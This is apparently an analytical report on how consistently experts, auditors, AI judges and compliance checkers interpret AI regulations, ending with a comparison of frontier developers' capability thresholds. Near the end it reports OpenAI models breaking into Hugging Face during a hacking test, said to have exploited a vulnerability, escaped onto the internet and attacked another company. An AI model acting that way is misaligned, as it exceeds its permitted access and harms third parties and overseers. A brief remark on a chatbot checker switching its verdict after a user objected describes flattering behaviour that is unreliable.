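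The same problem affected the study's AI judge, a model that rated the 37 requirements under the same guideline. It matched the experts' majority on all 37 for correctness and completeness, but a judge that rated everything high would have done the same. On clarity it matched the majority on 31, fewer than the 35 that such a judge would have matched. The majority found only two requirements unclear, and the model gave both a high score.

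The overall figures obscure some disagreements among the experts. One gave two requirements a 2 for correctness because the word "must" created an obligation that the Act didn't state, while another gave both a 5. The experts also judged each system's risk class. All five put the résumé tool in the high-risk class, so the entropy was zero. For the image tool, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one couldn't tell, giving an entropy of 1.37 bits. That case is better evidence of a problem in interpreting the law than any of the alphas in the table.

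A sixth expert rated only the résumé tool's requirements and scored 9 of 17 below 4 for clarity. None of the other five scored more than one of the same 17 that low. The researchers decided after receiving the ratings to leave this expert out of the main results, although including the answers would have changed no majority and moved alpha by at most 0.03. A better test would include deliberately flawed requirements, such as one that cites a duty the Act doesn't contain, and check whether the experts and the AI judge identify them.

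### Choosing a cut-off

Researchers often treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable, use results between 0.667 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions, and reject anything lower. These cut-offs come from Krippendorff and had a narrower purpose than their popularity suggests. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.8 figure to a comment he made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He observed that correlations between two coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8, which has little bearing on whether a medical device may go on sale.

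A fixed cut-off also gives different results depending on the statistic. For the 100 lopsided verdicts, kappa is 0.32, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.81, so the same data could count as unacceptable, tentative or reliable.

The ATLAS.ti manual recommends stricter criteria when a result could endanger someone's life. An alpha of 0.80 means that readers disagree one-fifth as much as they would by chance. The manual loosely describes it as 80% of the data being coded better than chance. The implications of this score for a regulator depend on how often systems fail.

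Suppose two assessors have a kappa of 0.80 and each fails half of all systems. They would disagree on 50% of systems by chance, and a kappa of 0.80 means they disagree one-fifth as often, on 10%. If one assessor fails a system, there is a 10% chance that the other would have passed it. If each assessor fails only 5% of systems and kappa is still 0.80, that chance rises to 19%. When both assessors fail the same share of systems, the chance is (1 − kappa) × (1 − share failed).

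A regulator can use this to set the required kappa according to how much disagreement it can tolerate. If 5% of systems fail, and the regulator wants no more than one in twenty failures to depend on who did the assessment, kappa has to be about 0.95. If it can tolerate three in ten, perhaps for a rule about formatting documentation, about 0.68 is enough. The regulator should choose the figure before seeing any data and compare it with the lower end of the interval, since an alpha estimated at 0.76 may really be 0.71. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that testing only whether agreement is better than chance is far too lenient.

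Missed violations need a separate limit, because assessors with a kappa of 0.95 could all misread a requirement in the same way. The cut-offs for agreement should not apply to cases the drafters deliberately left open.

A high coefficient doesn't guarantee that the remaining disagreement is harmless. Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known correct labels, added human-like errors and trained a neural network on the result. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and it performed better than its test scores suggested. When the errors came from overusing one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its test scores were then too high because the test data contained the same errors. For weak relationships in the data, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. A company that trains an automatic compliance checker on its engineers' verdicts could have the same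 problem. If some engineers habitually pass systems that fail under attack, the checker may learn to pass them too, and testing it against those engineers' other verdicts would overstate its accuracy.

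## Checking whether auditors reach the same verdict

Auditors and inspectors need the same kind of test as engineers. If one auditor would pass a system that another would fail, a company's result depends on which auditor it gets, however well its engineers understood the requirement.

### Giving assessors the same file

The simplest test is to give at least two assessors the same evidence. The organiser compiles one file on one version of a system, containing its test results, instructions and technical documentation, and does not change the file afterwards. The assessors read it separately, without knowing the others' verdicts.

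Each assessor gives a separate verdict on every requirement, since two assessors who both fail a hiring tool may have different reasons. With each verdict, the assessor records the passage it was based on, a one-sentence reason and any further evidence they would have asked for. The organiser collects these records before the assessors talk to each other and uses them to calculate agreement.

The assessors wait until then to discuss the requirements on which they differed. Suppose the tuberculosis software detects only 70 of every 100 cases on darker images, and this result appears in an appendix to its file. Assessor A passes the software on robustness and Assessor B fails it. If A overlooked the appendix, A will probably switch to a fail on seeing it, and the remedy is more careful reviewing. If A read the appendix but thinks a warning in the instructions makes the result acceptable, the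 two assessors interpret "appropriate" differently, and more careful reviewing won't resolve their disagreement.

The organiser should still report agreement from the verdicts auditors gave before any discussion. Most companies will have one auditor, who has nobody to confer with, so agreement measured after a discussion would make ordinary audits look more consistent than they are.

The organiser can plant known violations in some of the files so that assessors have enough failures to find. Giving some assessors the same file again a few months later is also worthwhile, because an assessor who reverses their own verdict on unchanged evidence will not agree reliably with anyone else.

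### How far lawyers agree on paper

AIReg-Bench, a dataset by Marino and colleagues, comes close to this design. Companies publish almost no technical documentation, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 documentation excerpts about invented high-risk systems with eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the AI Act, which cover risk management (Article 9), data (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation.

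The six annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student, and three of them read each excerpt. The annotators attended a training session and were told to spend an hour studying the Act and about 20 minutes on each excerpt. They could look things up but could not use a language model. They scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and explained the score in writing.

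The annotators' alpha was 0.651, slightly below the 0.667 that researchers often require even for tentative conclusions. One annotator's scores were about 0.9 points lower than the others', and another's were 0.6 points higher. A company could therefore expect a score about 1.5 points higher from the lenient annotator than from the harsh one. Without these two annotators, alpha was 0.786, so disagreement fell from 35% to 21% of the level expected by chance. However, dropping the most extreme annotators after seeing their scores will nearly always raise alpha, and Marino and colleagues kept both in their main results.

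The annotators disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, where the standard deviation of the three scores averaged 0.638 and 0.612 respectively. Scores of 3, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.47, and scores of 2, 3 and 4 have one of 0.82, so the typical disagreement was modest even on these two articles. The widest split was over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one annotator scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

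Annotators sometimes gave similar scores for different reasons. One excerpt described software that warns of traffic hazards. Its developer had trained it mostly on data from wealthy central districts, and it underestimated the danger elsewhere. The developer had measured this bias, reduced it somewhat and warned users about what remained. The annotators gave the excerpt a 2, a 3 and a 3 for compliance with Article 10. One annotator who gave a 3 complained that the excerpt didn't explain what effect the corrections had, while the other thought warning users was not enough. More information might have satisfied the first complaint, but the second would have required better software.

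The annotator who gave a 2 would have given a lower score if Article 10 had contained more definite limits. This points to a weakness in the scale, on which annotators rate the probability of compliance. A 3 can mean that the system is mediocre or that the annotator can't tell what the law requires. The three answers used for the drafters and engineers ("yes", "no" and "left open") would distinguish these two cases.

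Annotators could also mark an excerpt as difficult to assess, but they seldom did, perhaps because, like the judges in the insurance study, they didn't realise which of their verdicts other people would dispute.

More experience doesn't obviously solve the problem. For *PASTA*, a paper about a compliance tool of the same name, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) recruited three licensed lawyers with six to ten years of practice. Each lawyer separately judged 324 pairs, each pairing one section of a system's documentation with one article from either the AI Act or California's consumer privacy law. They rated from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was to the article and how badly it departed from the article's requirements.

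The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases rather than between the lawyers. It was 0.594 for violations and 0.639 for relevance. The lawyers took 8.7 hours on average, or about a minute and a half per pair, so haste may explain some of the disagreement.

The relevance score matters because assessors in real audits choose what to look at. These lawyers agreed only moderately about which parts of the documentation were relevant to an article, so they would probably have looked for evidence in different places.

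Neither study can show whether the lawyers read the law as its drafters intended. One of AIReg-Bench's creators, who worked on the method for generating the excerpts, had helped draft the codes of practice that accompany the AI Act. But the benchmark has no answer key from the people who wrote the Act's articles, and it uses the median of three annotators' scores as the reference answer for each excerpt. Yang and colleagues also used the median of their three lawyers' scores.

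### Software that gives verdicts

Marino and colleagues gave the same excerpts to ten language models and compared each model's scores with the annotators' median. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's scores were within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

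The model's 0.863 and the annotators' 0.651 measure different kinds of agreement, so they do not show that the model was more reliable than the lawyers. The 0.651 compares individual annotators with one another, while the 0.863 compares a model with their median score, which removes much of the effect of a harsh or lenient individual. For the credit-scoring excerpt with scores of 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5. A model that answered 5 would match it perfectly, even though one of the three annotators saw a very low probability of compliance.

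A fairer comparison used 60 excerpts to test whether a model could replace one of the three annotators. About 91% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least as close to the remaining annotators as the person it replaced. This is good evidence that it could stand in for a typical annotator, though it could also reproduce any misreadings the annotators shared.

The researchers also withheld the text of the law from one model, GPT-4o, and gave it only the article number. Its kappa dropped from 0.775 to 0.654, so the wording helped, but the model still matched the annotators fairly well without it. It may have learned the articles in training. It may also have scored the excerpts on a general sense of good practice, despite instructions not to. Human assessors could do the same, and withholding the text from a random half of them would be a simple way to measure how much they rely on it.

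Models differ in strictness, as people do. The most lenient, o3 mini, scored above the median on 54% of excerpts and below it on only 2%. A lenient model could affect every company that uses it, not just one auditor's clients.

The tool that Yang and colleagues built came within one point of their lawyers' median on 94% of violation scores. This figure overstates the tool's accuracy because most of the scored pairs involved little or no violation, and the tool tended to underrate the severe ones. The researchers also chose the sections of documentation in which the tool had found the most violations, so the test could not show whether lawyers would have found many violations in sections where the tool had found few.

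Many developers will probably encounter simpler tools first. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free checkers, most of them websites where users answer questions about a system and get a risk category and a list of duties. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Tao and colleagues wrote fact sheets on six scenarios, including emotion recognition at work, software that screens CVs, and a spam filter. They used these sheets to answer the questionnaires of eight checkers and collected the 48 resulting reports. This is a good way to test whether the checkers give the same risk label to the same scenario, but the researchers do not report how often the labels matched. They also didn't fix a correct label for each scenario, because the right answer can depend on details and exceptions. They have published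 the reports, so someone else could count the matches across all 168 comparisons (28 pairs of checkers on six scenarios).

Some of their examples show how the labels can diverge. One checker classed a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification". Another asked specifically about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to what the Act prohibits. A shop owner who scanned customers' faces at the door could get the label "prohibited" from the first checker but not from the second, because the people who wrote the questions had interpreted the ban differently.

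Given an identical prompt, a chatbot-based checker running on GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but the same checker running on GPT-5 classified it as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker switched from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. If an auditor changed a verdict this way in a meeting, colleagues would remember the first answer.

Even complete agreement on risk labels would not help an engineer who needs to know what "appropriate robustness" means. Only four of the 12 checkers covered Article 15, and none of the eight questionnaires did. On average, 65% of the sentences in a user's report contained a hedge like "may" or "likely", which makes it hard to say what verdict some reports gave.

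### When assessors gather their own evidence

Auditors seldom have a complete file when they start a full audit. Marino and colleagues interviewed six compliance experts, who said there was no universal standard for what an assessor should examine. Technical documentation is often the main source, but assessors may also read source code, interview staff and go back to the company with more questions. The researchers cite one estimate that an assessment takes up to two and a half days, compared with 20 minutes for an AIReg-Bench excerpt.

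Two auditors can therefore disagree because they collected different evidence. To separate this from a difference in interpretation, each auditor can complete a full audit, and then both can judge their combined evidence separately before they talk. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 40 requirements after their own audits and on 5 after reading the combined evidence. Most of the original disagreement then came from differences in what they had collected, and at most 5 requirements may need clearer wording. Giving auditors a list of mandatory tests might prevent the disagreements caused by different evidence.

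In New York City, nobody checked whether auditors would reach the same verdict, and two public bodies that reviewed the same companies got very different results. The city's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool selects or scores people by sex, race and ethnicity.

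In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how well DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP found one case of non-compliance in bias audits published by 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential issues.

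Some companies may have had more than one of the 17 issues, so the figures don't give a rate of agreement. If each issue involved a different company, and DCWP's one case was among them, the two bodies disagreed about 16 of the 32 companies. If the 17 issues involved only five companies, including the one DCWP had caught, they disagreed about four.

Differences in effort probably explain much of the gap. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither. The Comptroller blamed this for the inadequate reviews. DCWP said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

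Differences in interpretation could still explain some of the gap. Timko and Schmidt report that the problems the Comptroller found concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an auditor was independent enough. They have less room to disagree about whether a company posted its results, although the law also requires it to post them "clearly and conspicuously". Neither account breaks the 17 issues down by kind, and the Comptroller called them only potential violations.

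The Comptroller's reading could also be wrong. DCWP wrote the detailed rules that implement the law, so its staff are better placed to know what the drafters of those rules intended. But a quick review that ignored the agency's own workbook is poor evidence of that intent.

DCWP could have settled much of this by reviewing the 32 companies again with the workbook and technical help. This would have separated issues its staff had missed, which they would now accept, from differences in interpretation, where they would still reject the issue. DCWP agreed to consult the technology office and improve its future reviews, but declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

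The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with posted audits, so all of them had published something. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff also searched federal employment-discrimination cases and Federal Trade Commission complaints for other companies that the law might cover. Gerchick (2025) collected every bias audit that could be found by early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law applies when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer who reads those conditions narrowly may decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. That reading might be the most disputed, but the company would not be among the 32.

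### The 80% target in web accessibility

People who test websites for accessibility have a longer record of trying to make assessors agree. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), requirements for making pages usable by people with disabilities. Software can test some of these requirements, but many need a person. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an image described to blind users as a "red, white, and blue bird". An automated test would accept this description, but a person would see that the image is the American Airlines logo and that the description should say so.

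In a 2003 document for WCAG 2.0, the drafters said they would count a requirement as reliably testable by people if they believed that "at least 80% of knowledgeable human evaluators would agree on the conclusion" (quoted in List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much*). The working group was still discussing the definition two years later, as an email by Slatin (2005) shows. Someone replying to Slatin suggested that the figure would be more credible if evaluators worked separately, so that they could not influence one another.

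The 80% target is less demanding than it may sound. It is met if eight of ten evaluators give the same verdict, even though only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of evaluators (64%) agree. A regulator who copies the figure should specify whether it means the share of evaluators who give the same verdict or the share of pairs that agree.

*Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) tested the 80% agreement target by having 25 experienced evaluators check four web pages against WCAG 2.0. The pages differed in layout, complexity and accessibility. Agreement almost never reached 80% and averaged 70–75%, and the evaluators' error rate was about 29%. Everyone checked the same pages, so page selection can't explain the disagreement. It could add to disagreement in audits of large websites, where auditors often check only a sample of pages.

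The researchers also tested beginners with some training. The beginners agreed with one another as much as the experienced evaluators did, but their results were 6–13% less valid. Measuring only agreement would have made the two groups look equally good. Experience helped most with avoiding false alarms, with an improvement of 19%.

Combining the findings of two experienced evaluators who had worked separately gave the best results, but the pair caught at most 76% of the real problems, and 24% of their combined findings were false positives. If AI audits behaved similarly, paying for a second auditor would be worthwhile but would still leave about a quarter of the violations undetected. The exact figures may not apply to AI systems, which differ from web pages. Brajnik and colleagues thought that letting evaluators discuss their findings might raise agreement, but they knew of no study that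 had tested this.

By then the drafters had dropped the number. MacDonald (2013) asked on the working group's mailing list what had happened to it. The closest wording MacDonald could find in the published guidance was that people must be able to decide whether a page meets a requirement "with a high level of confidence".

Alex Li of Microsoft answered that there was nothing scientifically significant about 80% and that ten evaluators were too few to measure it. Gregg Vanderheiden, who had helped with the drafting, replied that 80% was one of several figures the group discussed while deciding how reliable a requirement had to be before they included it. Naming a number made no sense because the group was never going to run a test with ten or fifty experts each time it wrote or edited a requirement. It relied on its own judgement and public comments.

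Vanderheiden answered the charge of arbitrariness by saying that every threshold in science is arbitrary in that sense, which is fair. The more serious problem is that the drafters had replaced a testable prediction about other people with a statement about confidence. MacDonald suspected that agreement among experts and a high level of confidence were "not necessarily the same thing". The insurance study supports that suspicion, since most of its participants were confident even where they disagreed.

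## Comparing how AI developers define dangerous capability

Unlike website auditors, who work from the same guidelines, developers of the most capable AI models each write their own safety framework. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Suppose one developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold and a competitor with a similar model does not. The models may really differ, the companies may have chosen different thresholds, or their staff may interpret similar wording differently. Comparing the texts is the first step in separating the last two explanations.

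### Fixing the version and splitting the threshold

Frameworks change often, so researchers should save a copy of each one and record its version and date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the ninth version and the fifth in less than five months. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in late May, so a comparison from early May would now describe an outdated threshold.

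OpenAI's definition is harder to establish. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. By then, OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's top threshold for hacking ability. *Path to Astra*, a pre-release update from OpenAI, restates that threshold almost word for word but replaces "a tool-augmented model" with "the model". Someone using only the restatement might test the model without extra software tools and get a lower result.

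If the comparison includes companies' verdicts on their own models, it should match each verdict to the version of the company's definition that was in force at the time.

The researchers then split every threshold into five parts: who gets help from the model, what they can do with it, what baseline the company compares this with, how likely or certain the effect has to be, and what the company must do next. Two coders, who shouldn't work for any of the companies, separately copy out the phrase that supplies each part, or write "not stated". Replacing names like "Google" with "the company" would help keep a coder's opinion of a developer from affecting how generously they read its text.

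### Three definitions of automated AI research

Developers watch for models that can do AI research because faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's April 2025 text and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. For OpenAI, the table uses "Critical", the higher of its two levels.

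Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a replacement test (whether a model could do researchers' jobs) and a speed test (whether AI progress has accelerated). Anthropic and OpenAI consider a threshold crossed if a model meets either test, while Google DeepMind sets a separate threshold for each.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work the model can do | "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Not stated | "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" |
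| How well | "fully substitute" | "superhuman research-scientist agent" | "fully automate" |
| At what cost | "within a factor of 5" | Not stated | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |
| How much faster progress has to be | Double the rate | Five times the rate | "substantially accelerating" |
| Baseline for speed | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help | Progress in 2024 | "historical rates" |
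| How certain | The company observes or expects the doubling, and AI research is a plausible cause | The model causes the speed-up, which lasts several months | The model "has been used" and progress has accelerated as a result |
| What must follow | Planned work on security, logging and alignment tests, with published risk reports | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Recommended security levels, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

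A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Each company measures a model against its own staff or progress, so the same model could cross a threshold at a small company but not at a large one. We can compare the texts alone by imagining three companies with identical staff and records, each with copies of the same two hypothetical models.

Model X finished training last week, and nobody has used it for research yet. Tests show it could do the job of every researcher and engineer at the company as well and as quickly as they do, but no better, and at three times their cost. The company expects it to speed up progress by only a fifth, because a shortage of computer chips limits how many experiments anyone can run.

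Model Y has been in use for a year. It can't run a project, and people still choose the problems and check the results. With its help, progress has been twice as fast as in 2024, the company's best period before AI contributed much. Without the model, the company would have expected progress to match the 2024 rate. It thinks Model Y is the main reason for the speedup and expects the model's successor to speed things up further.

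| Threshold | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic, speed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI Critical, replacement | Probably not crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI Critical, speed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind, replacement | Probably not crossed | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind, speed | Not crossed | Probably crossed |

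Model X meets Anthropic's replacement test because three times the cost is within a factor of five. Few people would call three times the cost "approximately comparable", so Model X probably falls short of Google DeepMind's replacement test. It can't meet Google DeepMind's speed test yet, since that threshold applies only to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development. Anthropic's speed test also counts acceleration that the company expects, so Anthropic could act before the acceleration happened.

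OpenAI's entry for Model X depends on what "superhuman" means. If it means better than the best human researchers at the work itself, Model X doesn't qualify. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model day and night, and somebody could reasonably call that superhuman even if each copy is only as good as a person. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework has no criterion separating a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. That criticism seems right for the replacement test. The speed test is much more definite, but a company can apply it only after the acceleration has gone on for months.

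The gap between Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold increase is also smaller than it looks, because the baselines differ. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the 2024 rate of progress, while Anthropic's rises if progress without AI help speeds up, for instance because the company hires more people or buys more chips. If Anthropic's baseline reached 2.5 times the 2024 rate, doubling it would give five times the 2024 rate, and both tests would require the same speed.

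OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches if its impact, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The hypothetical Model Y probably reaches it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. This finding doesn't show whether Astra would cross Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated research, because neither company has a level that corresponds to High.

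### How far two coders would agree

Treating the replacement and speed tests of Anthropic and Google DeepMind separately, and adding OpenAI's High and Critical levels, gives six thresholds. With five parts each, there are 30 cells to fill. Suppose the coders mark each cell as "specified" or "left to the company", with these invented results:

| | Coder B: specified | Coder B: left to the company |
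|---|---|---|
| Coder A: specified | 16 | 3 |
| Coder A: left to the company | 3 | 8 |

The coders agree on 24 of 30 cells, or 80%. Each marks 19 cells as specified, so they would agree on about 54% by chance, and kappa is 0.57. If five of the six disagreements are in the row on how certain an effect has to be, the coders agree on 23 of the other 24 cells. Readers can then treat that row with suspicion and trust most of the table, even though kappa alone might make the whole comparison look doubtful.

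Coders are likely to disagree about the words "historical rates". One might count them as a specified baseline, since they give something to compare with. Another might say the company can choose the baseline, because the text doesn't specify which years. The coding instructions should settle such questions with examples from frameworks outside the comparison. As with auditors, the researchers should calculate agreement before the coders discuss their answers.

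Coders may also disagree about where one part ends and the next begins. Google DeepMind's cost limit could fall under either what the model can do or the baseline, because it compares the model's cost with that of human staff. Researchers should correct such disagreements, which are about the table and not the policy, before they calculate anything.

### Different policies and different readings

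One company may choose to act when progress doubles, and another when it increases fivefold. People can argue about which policy is wiser, but neither company has misread anything. This differs from a case where two engineers read the same framework and disagree about whether a model has crossed its threshold.

Researchers can separate the two by asking staff from different companies to apply one another's frameworks to the same vignette. Suppose ten engineers from each of two developers read the description of Model Y and then apply three speed tests to it, without knowing whose tests they are. These results are invented:

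| Speed test | Said "crossed", Developer 1 | Said "crossed", Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the rate without AI help | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Five times the 2024 rate | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Progress "substantially accelerating" | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Both groups say that Model Y passes the test for doubling and fails the one for a fivefold increase, so those two rows differ because the policies set different thresholds. In the last row, the groups judged the same model against the same words, so their disagreement comes from how they read those words. To find out which group is right, researchers would need the verdicts of the people who wrote "substantially accelerating".

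A company might also have an unpublished internal definition of "substantially". Its staff would then agree with one another and with the drafters, while outsiders would have to guess what the word meant. That would be acceptable for running the company, but an outside auditor could not use the published text to check the company's verdict.

Some policy differences are easy to miss because the companies use such similar words, as in their thresholds for helping people without expert knowledge to make weapons. The table compares Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI's High threshold for the same field, and Google DeepMind's threshold, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

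| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Amount of help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Baseline | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
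| Resulting harm | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "known biological or chemical threats" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same person in their thresholds, but OpenAI specifies that the person's background must be "relevant". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example, so a civil engineer would count under its threshold. A reader of OpenAI's threshold might say that the engineer's background isn't relevant to biology. Google DeepMind defines its group by resources instead, which might include a poorly funded specialist but exclude a wealthy amateur.

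The companies' choice of baseline matters more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure a model's added help against a world without modern chatbots. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, and its example of a baseline for that threshold is a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023." A new model that helped a user no more than the best 2023 models did would provide no added help by Anthropic's example, but could still provide some by OpenAI's baseline. An evaluator who borrowed a test from a company with a different baseline would measure against the wrong one unless they changed the control group.

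Google DeepMind's threshold also requires different evidence from OpenAI's. It depends on expected harm, which is roughly the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so the evaluator has to estimate how many people would attempt one. Two evaluators who agree about a model's knowledge of biology may still disagree about that estimate. OpenAI's threshold is about what the model enables a person to do, which an evaluator can study in an experiment without estimating how many people would try.

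The companies also define very large harm differently. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead of adopting a legal definition, and for novel weapons it gives the consequences of COVID-19 as the minimum. A coder who recorded both as "very large harm" would hide a difference of perhaps a thousandfold in the number of deaths.

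### One incident and two conditions

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had been treating its newest released model as having High capability in cybersecurity. Outside experts disagreed about whether the break-in showed that one of its models had reached the Critical level.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many important systems that are "hardened", meaning well defended. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

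Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the model had exploited an unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Wildeford thought that if this didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold works. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control over a computer's operating system.

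The two experts may have had different conditions in mind, in which case they could agree about each one and still seem to contradict each other. The condition about zero-day exploits includes severity, and a single break-in could hardly prove that a model can find flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems. Wildeford's list fits the condition about novel attacks better, because it describes a whole operation. An interviewer could check by asking both experts to judge each condition separately.

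They may also have disagreed about the facts. Outsiders in July knew little about how much the models had done unaided or how well Hugging Face had defended itself, and "hardened" is itself vague. A vignette that fixed those facts would show how much of the disagreement came from the wording. OpenAI's November 2026 assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes, rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity, but it covers later models and doesn't settle whether the July incident met the definition.

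OpenAI and its critics had already disagreed about what the framework required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Ambiguity inside one company

A framework can be ambiguous even within the company that wrote it, where staff can ask the drafters what they meant. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several cases from the previous year in which it had not fully met its policy's requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and said that the policy's definition of the interval had been ambiguous. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay.

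A later ambiguity was in the wording of a threshold itself. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described a speed-up that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could be clearer, and Anthropic acknowledged that people could have taken it to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Version 3.1, five weeks later, clarified that it meant the first.

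The two readings can lead to different verdicts. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If AI made researchers twice as productive, and this doubled the rate at which algorithms improve without affecting the supply of chips, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year while computing power still tripled. The resulting 27-fold improvement equals a year and a half of normal progress, so the company would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but not on the one Anthropic chose.

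Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. It may well describe what the drafters had always meant. But it also lets the company go further before it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic published it after outsiders had noticed the problem. If a few drafters had recorded how they would judge the 27-fold case before version 3.0 came out, their answers would have removed the doubt about what they originally meant.

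### Asking 16 employees whether a model had crossed the threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, defines this threshold as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...".

The company had planned to rule this out with benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which the tasks could no longer do so. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job with the scaffolding available then or in the near future. Scaffolding is the software around a model that supplies it with tools,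 memory and instructions.

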